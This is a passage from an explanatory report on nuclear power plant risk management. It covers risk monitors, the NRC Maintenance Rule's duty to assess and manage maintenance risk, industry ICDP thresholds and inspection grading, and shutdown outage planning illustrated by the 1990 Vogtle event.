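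*Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches* (Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "dynamic PRA" for models that simulate how an accident unfolds over seconds or hours, including the interactions between people and equipment. A risk monitor is not dynamic in this sense, even if it updates every hour, because it changes the plant's starting condition but the event trees and fault trees behind it remain static.

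### Failure rates that follow the condition of the machine

A risk monitor normally assigns every available diesel the average chance of failing, even when it has perfect data on what is in service. Suppose diesel A is out at the invented plant, and vibration readings suggest that diesel B's chance of failing is 0.15 instead of 0.05. The CDF would be 463 per million, nearly three times the 163 on the display. Updating the average from years of test records is a separate task and would not reveal a bearing that began to wear last week.

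Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2014) stated that the risk monitors of the time did not account for deteriorating equipment, and proposed feeding them real-time information about each component's condition. The laboratory later built a prototype for small advanced reactors, with failure probabilities that change over time, and tested it on a hypothetical PRA. The 2024 review found that monitors still generally use average failure data for each type of equipment. It also described a newer method that combines risk monitoring with predictions of equipment health, whose developers had tried it on a simplified level 1 model.

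Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved closer to real plant data, but mostly outside the CDF calculation. At the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* conference in June 2025, researchers from the University of Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory compared online fault trees with a method that judges a system's health by its remaining margin to failure. In 2026, Congjian Wang of the Idaho laboratory presented a method that estimates equipment reliability from monitoring data, with an uncertainty for each estimate. *Machine Learning–Based Uncertainty Quantification for Condition Monitoring in Nuclear Power Plant* applies Wang's method to generation risk, which concerns lost electricity output, not core damage.

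Bui and colleagues tried to calculate common-cause failure from physical causes instead of from past events. They simulated one brass coupling in the lubricating-oil system of two diesels over 40 years, including vibration cracks and faulty repairs. Uncertainty about faulty repairs affected the result more than uncertainty about the metal did. When the team combined the simulation with the industry data, the alpha factor fell by only 1.6 per cent, because the coupling accounted for one of the 52 diesel failures on record. A plant would need many such simulations to make much difference to its risk monitor's results.

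The NRC is following these developments. Its staff's slides for a May 2026 presentation (NRC 2026) cover "digital twins", which are virtual copies of a component or system updated to match the real one, and condition monitoring for routine equipment tests. An NRC meeting summary from the same year records significant interest in using AI to analyse sensor data and diagnose the cause of alarms. It also notes that Idaho National Laboratory had obtained more than 1,000 sensor hours of data from utilities to test its algorithms.

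This work is still some way from producing a monitor whose CDF rises when a bearing runs hot. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) listed real-time assessment from plant health data among the "foreseen outcomes" of its research, and in July 2026 Bui and colleagues still described conventional PRA as largely static. The published trials used simplified models, single components or measures other than core damage, and none shows a plant using condition-based failure rates in the monitor its operators consult each day.

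## What must a US plant do before it takes equipment out of service?

Before maintenance starts, the operator of a US reactor must assess how much the work will raise the plant's risk, and must then manage the increase. Paragraph (a)(4) of a federal regulation called the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65) requires this whether or not the plant has a risk monitor. At first the rule only encouraged such assessments. The NRC made them compulsory in 1999, partly because its inspectors had found plants skipping them.

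### A rule that said "should"

In the 1980s, faults in equipment outside the safety systems caused many sudden reactor shutdowns, and existing regulations did not cover most of that equipment. L. Joseph Callan, then the NRC's most senior staff official, gives this as the origin of the Maintenance Rule in *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (1997). In *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)* (1998), he adds that NRC teams inspected maintenance at every plant in the late 1980s and found that planners commonly ignored risk when they scheduled work.

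The NRC issued the Maintenance Rule in July 1991 and gave owners five years to prepare for it. Most of the rule concerns whether maintenance works. Owners set goals for their equipment, monitor its performance and correct what falls short. One sentence dealt with the risk of the maintenance itself, saying that an assessment of all the equipment out of service "should be taken into account". Because "should" creates no obligation, the NRC could urge plants to make the assessment but could not penalise those that didn't.

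Plants were doing more of their maintenance with the reactor running. According to an industry executive cited in *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule* (Callan 1997), this was part of the reason the median refuelling outage fell from about 78 days in 1990 to 52 in 1995. Senior NRC managers who toured plants in mid-1994 were concerned to find that planners, shift crews and managers often did not know which combinations of equipment were risky to take out of service at the same time.

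Owners relied on their technical specifications, the part of a plant's licence that states which equipment must work and how long each item may be out before the reactor has to shut down. The NRC had based those time limits on one random failure at a time, so they did not protect against owners deliberately removing several items at once. An owner could meet every limit and still put the plant at high risk for short periods. At the imaginary plant with a steam pump, for example, overhauling the pump and a diesel together raised the CDF to more than 160 times its level with everything available, and separate limits on each would not have prevented this.

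### What the inspectors found

After the rule took effect in July 1996, NRC teams inspected each site's programme. They checked the procedures and then a sample of maintenance jobs to see whether anyone had assessed the configuration. Callan reported the results twice.

| | Reports issued by 27 May 1997 | Reports issued by 20 April 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites inspected | 21 | 50 |
| Sites that had skipped at least one assessment | 5 | 5 |
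| Sites with weaknesses but no skipped assessment found | 11 | 19 |
| Sites with no weaknesses found | 5 | 26 |

Every site had a programme for making the assessments, even though the rule did not require one, but many of the programmes did not work well. Inspectors found failings at about three quarters of the first 21 sites and about half of all 50. If they carried the early verdicts over unchanged, they found no skipped assessments at the 29 sites added later, weaknesses at 8 of them and no failings at the other 21. Practice was probably improving before the NRC changed the rule, perhaps because owners had read the early reports. But the inspectors saw only a sample of jobs at each site, so they may have missed some skipped assessments.

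An assessment tool can give false comfort when its users don't know its limits, as happened at the Surry plant in Virginia. Staff there used a colour-coded matrix of equipment combinations, but it covered only 12 of 44 items of high safety significance. Schedulers and operators did not realise how few combinations it included. One of the reactors had been running since April 1996 with a spray valve unavailable and a leaking relief valve blocked. Inspectors who arrived in January 1997 found five occasions on which staff had taken further equipment out of service without accounting for the two valves. Three of these involved an emergency diesel generator.

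The Perry plant in Ohio had analysed a planned outage of one division of its safety equipment, including a diesel generator, and estimated a CDF of 77 per million reactor-years. Two more systems then went out of service for unplanned repairs. Nobody analysed the new combination, which could have been risky enough for the plant's own procedures to require extra precautions. At Cooper, in Nebraska, inspectors found 20 jobs that staff had added to the weekly schedules with no apparent assessment, though none of the resulting configurations seemed high-risk. The NRC cited both plants under a separate quality-assurance rule on following procedures, because the maintenance rule said only that plants "should" assess such outages, which the NRC could not enforce.

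The NRC's claim that some skipped assessments hid a significant rise in risk therefore needs to be read with some care. Inspectors did not calculate the risk in every case, and Callan wrote only that some plants appeared to have been at substantially greater risk than their owners realised. He was more worried by the lack of awareness, because staff who miss a modest increase may also miss a large one.

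At the five sites where the 1997 results showed no weaknesses, risk analysts tended to be involved at every stage of planning and in regular contact with the operators. These sites also had a way to deal with unplanned work. Software alone did not guarantee these practices. Millstone 3 used the EOOS software and cautiously assumed that all the work scheduled for a day would happen at once. Grand Gulf also had EOOS, but its staff once took a diesel out for preventive maintenance without running the program.

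### From "should" to "assess and manage"

In August 1997 Callan's staff gave the Commission, the appointed body that heads the NRC, three options. It could leave the rule alone, replace "should" with "shall", or rewrite the paragraph to include technical criteria for the assessments and perhaps numerical limits on risk. The staff pointed out that if only the word changed, a plant could use a poor method, accept more risk than the NRC thought prudent, and still comply as long as it had made an assessment. A full rewrite would have prevented this, but it would have cost plants and the NRC much more and overlapped with other rules.

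The Commission made the assessment compulsory and extended it to repairs as well as preventive work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had itself asked in October 1997 for the rule to say "shall". The NRC staff thought the industry wanted credit for its assessments in other reforms, such as time limits based on calculated risk, and the NRC would not grant that credit for a voluntary programme.

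This agreement broke down over the detailed wording. The 1998 proposal would have required plants to use their assessments to stay out of "risk-significant configurations". The NRC received comments from 34 sources, and nearly all of them objected to this paragraph of the proposal (Travers 1999, *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*). The institute called the phrase new and subjective. William Travers, who had succeeded Callan, replied that it came from the NRC's explanation of the 1991 rule, but he accepted that readers could take it as a ban on every such configuration, no matter how small the risk or how short the time.

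The final text requires the plant to "assess and manage the increase in risk that may result" from the work. The word "manage" made the rule workable, because taking safety equipment out of service almost always raises the risk a little. The change also removed the only wording that prohibited a result rather than prescribing a process. As a result, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020), the paragraph "neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages incurring maintenance risk".

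Paragraph (a)(4) took effect on 28 November 2000, and its wording was almost the same when the NRC quoted it in 2018. It may now change, because Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final versions within 18 months, by November 2026.

### Which work the duty covers

The requirement covers repairs, preventive maintenance, routine tests, and tests after repairs. It applies whether the reactor is running or shut down. The plant may limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-based evaluation has found significant to public health and safety.

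The regulation doesn't specify how to assess or manage the risk. Most of the detail comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which the industry calls NUMARC 93-01 after the institute's predecessor. Under Section 11, which covers paragraph (a)(4), a plant can limit the assessment to the equipment in its level 1 PRA for internal events, plus anything else it has ranked as highly significant. A panel of the plant's experts can drop items that would not matter in any configuration.

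If only one item is being taken out of service, the technical specifications usually count as the assessment, because the NRC has already judged how long the plant can operate without it. Plant staff need to consider only unusual outside conditions, such as an approaching storm or an unstable grid. If two or more items will be out at the same time, the staff must assess the combination.

Plant staff can assess the risk with numbers, judgement, or both. A numerical assessment may use the PRA, a risk monitor, or a list of configurations analysed in advance. A judgement starts from the key safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor. Staff ask how many ways of performing each function will remain, how long the work will last, and how likely it is that an accident will require the missing equipment. They also ask whether the backup equipment has had problems recently and whether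 the work could itself cause an accident.

Maintenance can weaken a plant without taking any equipment out of service. Crews put up scaffolding, disconnect wires, hang lead shielding on pipes and remove flood barriers or doors. Under the guide, plants should include these temporary changes in the assessment. If a change will last more than 90 days with the reactor at power, the plant must also screen it under the regulation on design changes.

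A plant must meet all its other requirements even if the risk assessment gives a good result. If the technical specifications allow a diesel generator to be out of service for three days, the owner can't use a low calculated risk to justify a fourth.

The guide requires the plant to document its assessment process, but not the reasoning behind each assessment. Ordinary work-control records are enough to show that staff made one. This saves a lot of paperwork at a site that does many jobs a week, but someone who later questions a judgement may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The IAEA, by contrast, asked that every part of a living PRA be traceable to its source.

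### Why a repair doesn't wait for the calculation

The industry calls unplanned work "emergent." If a pump fails while a diesel generator is already disassembled, or a storm arrives early, the assessment made the week before no longer describes the plant, and staff have to redo it.

A plant doesn't have to redo its risk assessment before responding to a change in conditions. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells plants to reassess on a schedule that suits the seriousness of the change, without delaying operators or mechanics who are restoring equipment or taking precautions. If the crew returns the equipment to service before the reassessment is finished, the plant can drop the reassessment.

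For example, suppose diesel A at the two-diesel plant is out for an overhaul when diesel B fails. The CDF rises to 3,010 per million reactor-years, so the ICDP grows by about 0.34 in a million every hour. Within three hours it exceeds one in a million, the level at which the guide calls for special precautions. If an operator could get diesel B running again by resetting a tripped switch, spending the first hour at a risk monitor would add about 0.34 in a million to the ICDP without giving the crew any information they need to reset the switch.

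Once the obvious steps are under way, the calculation can show which of several broken items to restore first and which other jobs to stop. Early programmes were often weak on this point. The Hatch plant in Georgia told operators to restore the equipment with the highest risk achievement worth first, but it had calculated those values with only one item out of service at a time, so the order could be wrong when several were out.

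### The numbers in Section 11

The guide takes its main thresholds from an earlier EPRI guide to PRA applications. These thresholds apply to a single planned configuration and use the ICDP, which is the rise in CDF multiplied by the time spent in that configuration. A parallel set uses the incremental large early release probability (ILERP), calculated the same way from the LERF.

| ICDP | ILERP | What the guide advises |
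|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Normal work controls |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Consider factors that the numbers leave out, and set up risk management actions |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Do not normally enter the configuration voluntarily |

The release thresholds are a tenth of the core damage thresholds, so they are the stricter limit when more than one in ten of the extra core damage accidents would lead to a large early release, for example because the work also affects the containment.

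At the two-diesel plant, taking diesel A out of service raises the CDF by 142.5 per million reactor-years. The ICDP reaches 10⁻⁶ after about 61 hours and 10⁻⁵ after about 26 days. A seven-day overhaul has an ICDP of 142.5 per million × 168/8,760, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which falls in the middle band and requires risk management actions. If the plant could finish the job in two and a half days, normal work controls would be enough.

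The guide also has a threshold for the CDF itself, regardless of duration. Plants should carefully consider any configuration above 10⁻³ a year, or 1,000 per million reactor-years, before entering it voluntarily, and should stay in it only very briefly and with a clear understanding of what is causing the risk. Some of these configurations would not be caught using the ICDP bands alone. For example, having both diesels out for two hours gives an ICDP of about 0.7 in a million, which requires only normal controls, although the plant would be relying entirely on the crew's ability to restore power by other means. The CDF during those two hours is 3,010 per million reactor-years, three times the threshold. Having diesel A out during the storm in the earlier example also exceeds the threshold, at 1,540 per million.

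The NRC's guidance on paragraph (a)(4) has never endorsed 10⁻³ a year as a ceiling, though people often describe it as one. In May 2000 the NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* accepted Section 11 as a way to comply with the paragraph, but said the agency "neither endorses nor disapproves" of the value and was still studying whether to have a ceiling. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), the draft of a later guide, notes that readers could mistake the figure for an upper limit. The staff endorsed only the idea that plants should think carefully before exceeding it.

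The NRC accepted the ICDP bands without such a reservation, so they have a firmer standing, but they are not law either. A plant can use another method that satisfies the regulation. Under Section 11, each plant chooses its own thresholds, because designs and baseline risks differ. It can also base them on the increase in CDF or LERF instead of the ICDP, either as an absolute amount or relative to the baseline. In practice, the numbers take effect when a plant writes them into its own procedures, which NRC inspectors then check.

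### Colours and precautions

Plants added colours, which are not in Section 11, so that staff could see at a glance which controls applied. Many plants use four. Green normally means ordinary work controls. Yellow calls for some risk management actions, and orange calls for stronger ones and usually approval by senior managers. Red marks a configuration that the plant should not enter by choice. The boundaries differ from site to site, so a yellow day at one plant may be riskier than an orange day at another.

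According to the NRC, procedures typically either forbid planned work with an ICDP above 10⁻⁵ or allow it only under strict conditions, such as the plant manager's written permission and extensive precautions. The display can still turn red if equipment breaks down unexpectedly, and the crew must then get the plant out of that configuration.

Risk management actions serve three purposes. Some make people aware of the risk. For the seven-day overhaul of diesel A, the shift crew discusses the job and agrees to it, mechanics get a briefing on what could go wrong, and an engineer who knows the diesel attends the work. Other actions shorten the outage. The plant can have parts and tools ready before anyone opens the machine, let mechanics practise on a mock-up, and work through the night. If this cuts the overhaul to four days, the ICDP falls from 2.7 to about 1.6 in a million.

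The remaining actions reduce the risk while the diesel is out. The most obvious is to keep other work away from diesel B and the switchyard. If work in the switchyard doubled the chance of losing the grid for the week, the ICDP would rise to about 5.7 in a million. The plant could also bring in a portable generator. If the generator had a four in five chance of taking over when diesel B failed, the ICDP would fall to about 0.4 in a million, well inside the lowest band.

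Plants can't calculate the effect of most precautions this way. Nobody knows how much a briefing reduces the chance of a mistake, for example, and the guide does not expect plants to work it out. The threshold is therefore mainly a trigger: crossing it obliges people to take precautions whose effect they can't measure. The displayed number may not change even when those precautions make the job considerably safer.

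### Why a safer plant can get a worse colour

As the earlier example showed, making the rest of the plant safer can raise the ratio of the present CDF to the baseline. If the colour thresholds are multiples of the baseline, the display can then show a worse colour. Suppose the two-diesel plant's display turns yellow at twice the baseline CDF and orange at ten times. With diesel A out, the ratio is about 8, so the display shows yellow.

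If the owner then cuts the contribution of all other accident sequences from 10 per million to 1, the ratio rises to about 13, and the same overhaul shows orange. Staff need more approvals and precautions for a job that adds the same risk as before.

Setting thresholds as multiples of baseline risk also lets riskier plants add more risk. Under a tenfold threshold, a plant with a baseline of 5 per million would turn orange at 50 per million, while one with a baseline of 100 per million would turn orange at 1,000. The second plant could therefore add 20 times as much risk before turning orange.

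A ratio has an advantage when the PRA is uniformly pessimistic. If analysts had doubled the frequency of every initiating event out of caution, the ICDP would be double its correct value, but the ratio would still be correct. But real errors are rarely that uniform. The NRC's inspectors need a measure that means the same thing at every plant, so if a plant bases its colours on a different measure, they may have to convert the results into probabilities.

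### Adding up the risk, and when to start again from zero

A colour based on the present CDF does not reflect how long an outage has lasted, so plants also track cumulative risk. Cooper's engineers were already tracking both the instantaneous and the cumulative risk of maintenance when the inspectors came in 1996.

A plant that adds up risk over time has to decide when to reset the total to zero. Section 11 lets it count over the length of a particular configuration or over a fixed interval, such as a shift or a week. The choice can determine whether the plant has to take precautions. Suppose diesel A is out for four days, which gives an ICDP of about 1.6 in a million and calls for precautions. If the plant instead resets the total at the end of each Sunday, a job that runs from Friday morning to Tuesday morning counts as about 1.0 in a million in the first week and about 0.5 in the second.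 If the job starts on Saturday, both parts stay below the threshold, and the plant needs only its normal controls.

Counting by configuration has its own loophole. Two outages of 60 hours each add a risk just below one in a million, although together they add as much risk as one outage of five days. A planner may split a long job without trying to exploit the loophole, because splitting can be a sensible way to give the plant a period with both diesels available.

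The thresholds for single jobs don't limit the total risk over a year, so the total needs a separate limit. A plant that kept each week's ICDP just under one in a million would never leave the lowest band, yet it could accumulate about 52 in a million a year. That is more than twice the two-diesel plant's entire baseline of 20.5 in a million.

Part of that limit comes from the rest of the Maintenance Rule, which requires owners to set goals that restrict how much time important equipment spends out of service. The Nuclear Energy Institute also advises plants that often need risk management actions to review their past outages periodically and estimate the effect on the yearly average. This advice is loose, since plants only "should consider" such measures and may do the review without numbers. If a plant permanently changes its maintenance practice so that equipment will be out more often,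 it should judge the change against the NRC's separate criteria for lasting increases in risk. In 1997 the Commission had the option of setting a fixed limit on cumulative risk but did not choose it.

### Fire

Under the early versions of the guide, plants needed to consider a fire inside the plant only if one was imminent or very likely during the work. The industry and the NRC staff later agreed that this was not enough. A revision that the NRC endorsed in May 2012 added fire to the assessment for a running reactor, and plants had until December 2013 to apply it.

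During maintenance, welding and grinding can start a fire, and crews may switch off detectors or sprinklers or prop open fire doors. Separate fire regulations already covered these risks. The revised guide covers a risk they left out, the removal of equipment that the plant would need to cool the reactor after a fire started somewhere else.

Suppose the cables for both diesels at the two-diesel plant pass through one room, and only diesel A's cables have a fireproof barrier. The PRA for internal events gives the same CDF of 163 per million whichever diesel is out. But if diesel A is out, a fire in that room would also disable diesel B and leave the plant with neither. Taking out diesel A is therefore worse than taking out diesel B, and a monitor without a fire model would not show this. The guide tells plants to account for this difference between protected and unprotected equipment.

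Many plants lacked a fire PRA that they could combine with their other results, so the guide lets them assess fire risk qualitatively. A plant can apply the precautions of the next higher band, or it can use a table based on how many ways of preventing core damage would remain after a fire. If at least one remains, the plant needs extra precautions only when the equipment is out for more than 30 days. If none remains, it needs them after 3 days and should avoid an outage of more than 30 days. In the cable-room example, a seven-day overhaul of diesel A would call for precautions if the plant had no other way to cool the core. The staff might post a fire watch in the room and forbid welding there for the week.

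The NRC did not accept all of this. The guide says that some fires leave no way to save the core, whatever equipment is in service, and recommends leaving them out of the assessment because maintenance doesn't change the outcome. The NRC disagreed in its 2018 draft because the law requires every plant to keep one set of shutdown equipment safe from any fire. It wanted plants to assess maintenance on that equipment instead of leaving such fires out.

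### How the NRC grades a failure

NRC inspectors who find that a plant has broken paragraph (a)(4) grade the failure under Appendix K of the agency's procedure for rating inspection findings. The grade depends on how far the plant underestimated the risk, not on how high the risk was. Inspectors, or NRC analysts using the agency's own model of the plant, work out the correct ICDP and subtract the plant's figure to get what the NRC calls the risk deficit. If the plant made no assessment, the deficit is the whole ICDP.

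| Risk deficit, as a core damage probability | Grade before any credit for precautions |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Red |

These colours rate how serious a failure by the plant's staff was, and they are separate from the colours on the plant's risk monitor. Green is the mildest finding, but it still means there was a failure.

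The NRC illustrates the method with an invented plant that has a diesel, a heat exchanger and a circuit breaker out for up to 100 hours. The plant's staff calculate an ICDP of 10 in a million. They overlook work on a backup battery system and in the switchyard, with contractors using cranes nearby, and the job overruns by 18 hours. The correct ICDP is 82 in a million. Inspectors subtract the plant's 10, and then another 1 because plants need no special precautions for the first 1 in a million when the total is this large. The deficit is 71 in a million, which results in a yellow finding. Most of the error came from the overlooked work, since the overrun alone would have added less than 2 in a million to the plant's estimate.

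A plant can also assess the risk correctly and then fail to take the precautions in its procedures. The NRC has no way to calculate the effect of a missed briefing, so it uses a rule of thumb. It reduces its risk figure roughly threefold if the plant took one or two kinds of effective precaution, and tenfold if it took three or more. In another of the NRC's examples, a plant correctly calculates an ICDP of 4.1 in a million and marks the period orange. Its staff brief the crew and prepare the parts in advance, but do nothing to reduce the risk while the diesel is out. Because they took two kinds of precaution, the finding drops from white to green.

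If nobody at the two-diesel plant had assessed the seven-day overhaul, the deficit would be 2.7 in a million and the finding would be white. A threefold credit for good precautions would reduce the deficit to about 0.9 in a million, and the finding would be green. The grade therefore depends on the size of the credit, which is a convention.

The method is of little use when a plant assesses its risk entirely by judgement, because there is no figure to subtract. In those cases, NRC managers decide how serious the failure was, using the agency's own calculations where possible. A poor assessment does not violate paragraph (a)(4) if inspectors catch it before the work begins, though they can still record it as a deficiency.

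## How is risk managed while the reactor is shut down for refuelling?

Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for the whole outage. Most plants manage the risk by counting the ways they could perform each function that keeps the fuel safe at a given time. Planners compare each count with the number their procedures require and assign a colour based on the result. The Maintenance Rule's duty to assess and manage risk also applies during shutdown.

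### Why a shut-down reactor can overheat

A reactor splits atoms into radioactive fragments, which keep decaying and giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 15 megawatts one day after shutdown, 10 after four days and 4 after a month. The residual heat removal system carries this heat away by pumping the reactor's water through a cooler.

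Meanwhile, crews open or take out of service much of what protects the fuel. They take the lid off the reactor vessel, open hatches in the containment to bring equipment in, and overhaul pumps, transformers and diesel generators, often several at once. In pressurised water reactors they also drain some of the reactor's water so that they can work inside the steam generators. The Nuclear Energy Institute defines "reduced inventory" as a water level more than three feet below the flange where the lid bolts on. At "mid-loop", the water is lower still, below the top of the large pipes that lead out of the vessel.

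The time to boil is how long the water would take to reach boiling point if cooling stopped. It equals the heat needed to warm the water to that point, divided by the rate at which the fuel produces heat. If 60 tonnes of water at 50°C surround the fuel at mid-loop, warming it to 100°C takes about 12,600 megajoules. The water would start boiling after 21 minutes if cooling stopped on the fourth day of the outage, or after 52 minutes if it stopped a month into the outage. When the crew floods the space above the open vessel to move fuel, there might be 1,500 tonnes of water above and around the fuel. That water would take almost nine hours to start boiling if cooling stopped on the fourth day.

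The time to boil is a useful measure of how long the crew has to respond. Boiling doesn't damage the fuel until enough water has boiled away to uncover the core, but steam can make the crew's work much harder. The early days of an outage matter most because the fuel is hottest then and fewer backup systems can cope with the heat.

Low water also makes a loss of cooling more likely, because the pumps can draw in air. The NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) describes how the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana lost its cooling at mid-loop in July 1986. The crew had left a drain path open, so the level kept falling until the running pump began to fail. The water boiled about 45 minutes later. The written procedure for restarting the pump would not have worked with water that hot, so the operators had to improvise and took three hours to restore cooling.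 In every shutdown PRA of a pressurised water reactor that the NRC reviewed, loss of cooling at reduced water levels was a dominant source of core damage risk.

### Thirty-six minutes at Vogtle

On 20 March 1990, the first reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was about four weeks into a refuelling outage and at mid-loop. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), one of the two transformers that could bring outside power to its safety equipment was out for maintenance, leaving the other to supply both sides of the plant. Mechanics had also taken apart one of the reactor's two diesel generators. The vessel's lid was on, but the crew had not fully tightened its bolts, and two large containment hatches were open.

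At about 9:20 a.m., a truck carrying fuel and lubricants backed into a support for the power line to the working transformer. The safety equipment lost its outside power, and the cooling pump stopped. The remaining diesel started but shut down automatically after 80 seconds. Operators restarted it about 18 minutes after its first start, but it stopped after 70 seconds. At 9:56 they used an emergency start that bypassed most of the diesel's automatic protection. The diesel kept running, and they restarted the cooling pump.

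The fuel had been without cooling for 36 minutes, during which the water warmed from 90 to 136°F (32 to 58°C). At that rate it would have boiled about an hour later. Plant staff had declared a site area emergency, the second most serious of the four US emergency classes, and did not finish closing the containment until 11:03.

Outside power lines were still feeding the first reactor's ordinary equipment throughout, and the second reactor's electrical system was live except for a momentary interruption. But the design provided no easy way to connect either supply to the first reactor's safety equipment, and the operators had no procedure for doing it.

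The truck driver had gone into the switchyard to refuel a welding machine, but the machine did not need fuel. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25, Supplement 1* (1991) attributes the event to inadequate procedures and supervision, since the plant let any vehicle on official business enter the switchyard and stay there. A security escort was sitting in the cab, but nobody stood behind the truck to guide it. Afterwards the plant put up barriers, required the shift supervisor's permission for vehicles to enter, and moved the welding machines elsewhere.

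Maintenance workers had twice before caused similar losses of outside power at other plants, once by lowering an extension cord onto a line and once by raising a metal pole into one. Both times, the only available diesel started and kept the safety equipment running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the industry, reports in *Fission Stories #45* that a faulty sensor in the cooling system stopped Vogtle's diesel, and that the sensor had failed 69 times since 1985.

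The NRC later estimated that the event had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the highest figure among the 11 shutdown events it compared. The second highest was for an event at Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, three weeks before Vogtle. There too, one diesel was out for maintenance when the plant lost outside power, and a protective interlock kept the other from connecting until operators found the problem. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show that the combination of failures at Vogtle was not a fluke.

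### The industry's guide

The Vogtle incident prompted the NRC to study shutdown risk as a whole. Its staff concluded that plants had protected the public adequately, but traced the weaknesses they found mainly to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'" Practices varied widely across the 11 sites they visited in 1991. Some plants had backup cooling ready to use and written safety principles for outages, while others relied on the technical specifications or planned to improvise if something went wrong. People at several plants felt under pressure to shorten outages further than the NRC staff thought prudent.

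While this study was under way, the industry wrote NUMARC 91-06, its guide to managing outages. The guide treats good planning, based on a full understanding of the plant's weak points, as the best way to prevent shutdown accidents and limit their effects. It lists five key safety functions, which the Nuclear Energy Institute later adopted as the basis for assessing shutdown maintenance.

| Key safety function | An example of what can threaten it during an outage |
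|---|---|
| Removing decay heat | A cooling pump stops or draws in air |
| Keeping enough water in the reactor (inventory control) | Someone opens a valve that lets water drain out |
| Supplying electric power | Switchyard work cuts off the outside grid |
| Preventing an unwanted chain reaction (reactivity control) | Added water dilutes the boron that absorbs neutrons |
| Containing radioactive material | Cables or equipment keep the crew from closing a hatch in time |

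While the reactor is running, planners track which equipment is out of service. During an outage that list would be very long, so they track what is still available for each safety function instead. They also have to consider work that takes no equipment out of service but could disable a safety function if someone makes a single mistake. An example is operating a valve that could drain the reactor.

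The NRC staff thought the guide covered most of what a good outage programme needed, except for instruments and plans for keeping the fuel cool after a fire. They also considered tighter rules on equipment, and in 1997 they asked the Commission to publish for comment a proposed rule that would have required procedures for maintaining the safety functions during cold shutdown and refuelling. The voluntary guide remained the basis of US practice, and the compulsory assessments that began in 2000 built on it. Plants now typically monitor other functions besides the original five, such as cooling the spent fuel pool.

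### Three days of an outage

A safety function assessment tree is a decision tree that turns the count for one function into a colour. The first branches usually concern the condition of the reactor, such as whether the water level is high or low, which determines how many ways of performing the function the plant needs. Later branches depend on how many ways are available. As Weglian explains, software can use the logic of a fault tree to follow these branches without calculating probabilities.

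A hypothetical pressurised water reactor has two cooling trains, A and B. If both fail while the water level is low, the crew can let water flow into the reactor by gravity from a storage tank, and the boiling water will carry heat away through an opening in the reactor's piping. Setting this up takes 15 minutes, which is less than the time to boil, so the plant counts it as a third way to remove heat. The plant has two outside power lines and two diesel generators. Each generator can supply only the cooling pump on its own side.

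The plant requires two ways of removing heat and three power sources when the water level is low, but only one way of removing heat and two power sources when it is high. These numbers match limits that the NRC was considering in 1993. A function is rated green if more than the required number are available, yellow if exactly that number are, orange if the plant is one short, and red if it is two or more short or has none left.

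On Tuesday and Wednesday the reactor is at mid-loop, and electricians are working on outside line 1. The planners have scheduled a one-day overhaul of diesel A for Wednesday. By Thursday the electricians have finished, and the crew has flooded the space above the vessel with the water from the storage tank. Mechanics then take apart the pump of cooling train A.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
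|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Low | Low | High |
| Out of service | Line 1 | Line 1, diesel A | Cooling train A |
| Ways to remove heat, available and required | 3 of 2, green | 3 of 2, green | 1 of 1, yellow |
| Power sources, available and required | 3 of 3, yellow | 2 of 3, orange | 4 of 2, green |
| Power sources if diesel A's overhaul moves to Thursday | 3 of 3, yellow | 3 of 3, yellow | 3 of 2, green |

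The planners' original schedule leaves the plant on Wednesday with one outside power line and one diesel while the water is low, the same position Vogtle was in when the truck hit the support. Delaying diesel A's overhaul by a day changes Wednesday's power rating from orange to yellow and leaves Thursday's green. Losing diesel A matters very little on Thursday because the pump it would supply is already disassembled.

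The planners could also postpone the work on line 1, or bring in a portable generator and count it as a power source if the plant's procedures allow. But someone would have to test the generator, connect it and write instructions for using it, whereas moving the overhaul only requires the mechanics and parts to be available on Thursday.

### How planners use the software

This method is manageable by hand for two functions over three days, but a real outage involves thousands of jobs, and the condition of the plant can change several times a day. US plants have routinely evaluated shutdown risk since the early 1990s, and a program called Outage Risk Assessment and Management (ORAM) became one of the tools they use. It reads the outage schedule, runs the trees for each function and plots the colours over time.

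The two-reactor US site that Moreno and colleagues describe uses ORAM instead of EOOS for outages. Before each outage, specialists calculate how the heat from the fuel will fall with time. Risk analysts enter this curve in ORAM, along with the heat that the water can absorb at each level. If the time to boil is short, a tree can require more backups or exclude some of the slower ones.

The analysts begin by rerunning the previous outage's schedule and comparing the results with their records, to check that they have the right version of the model. They then assess the new schedule at least four times, at four, three, two and one months before the outage. For each period with an elevated colour, they find the cause and take it to a review meeting, where they recommend moving a job or adding precautions. If the operations and outage managers decide that the plant needs a contingency plan, such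 as a backup way of adding water, the analysts add it to the model.

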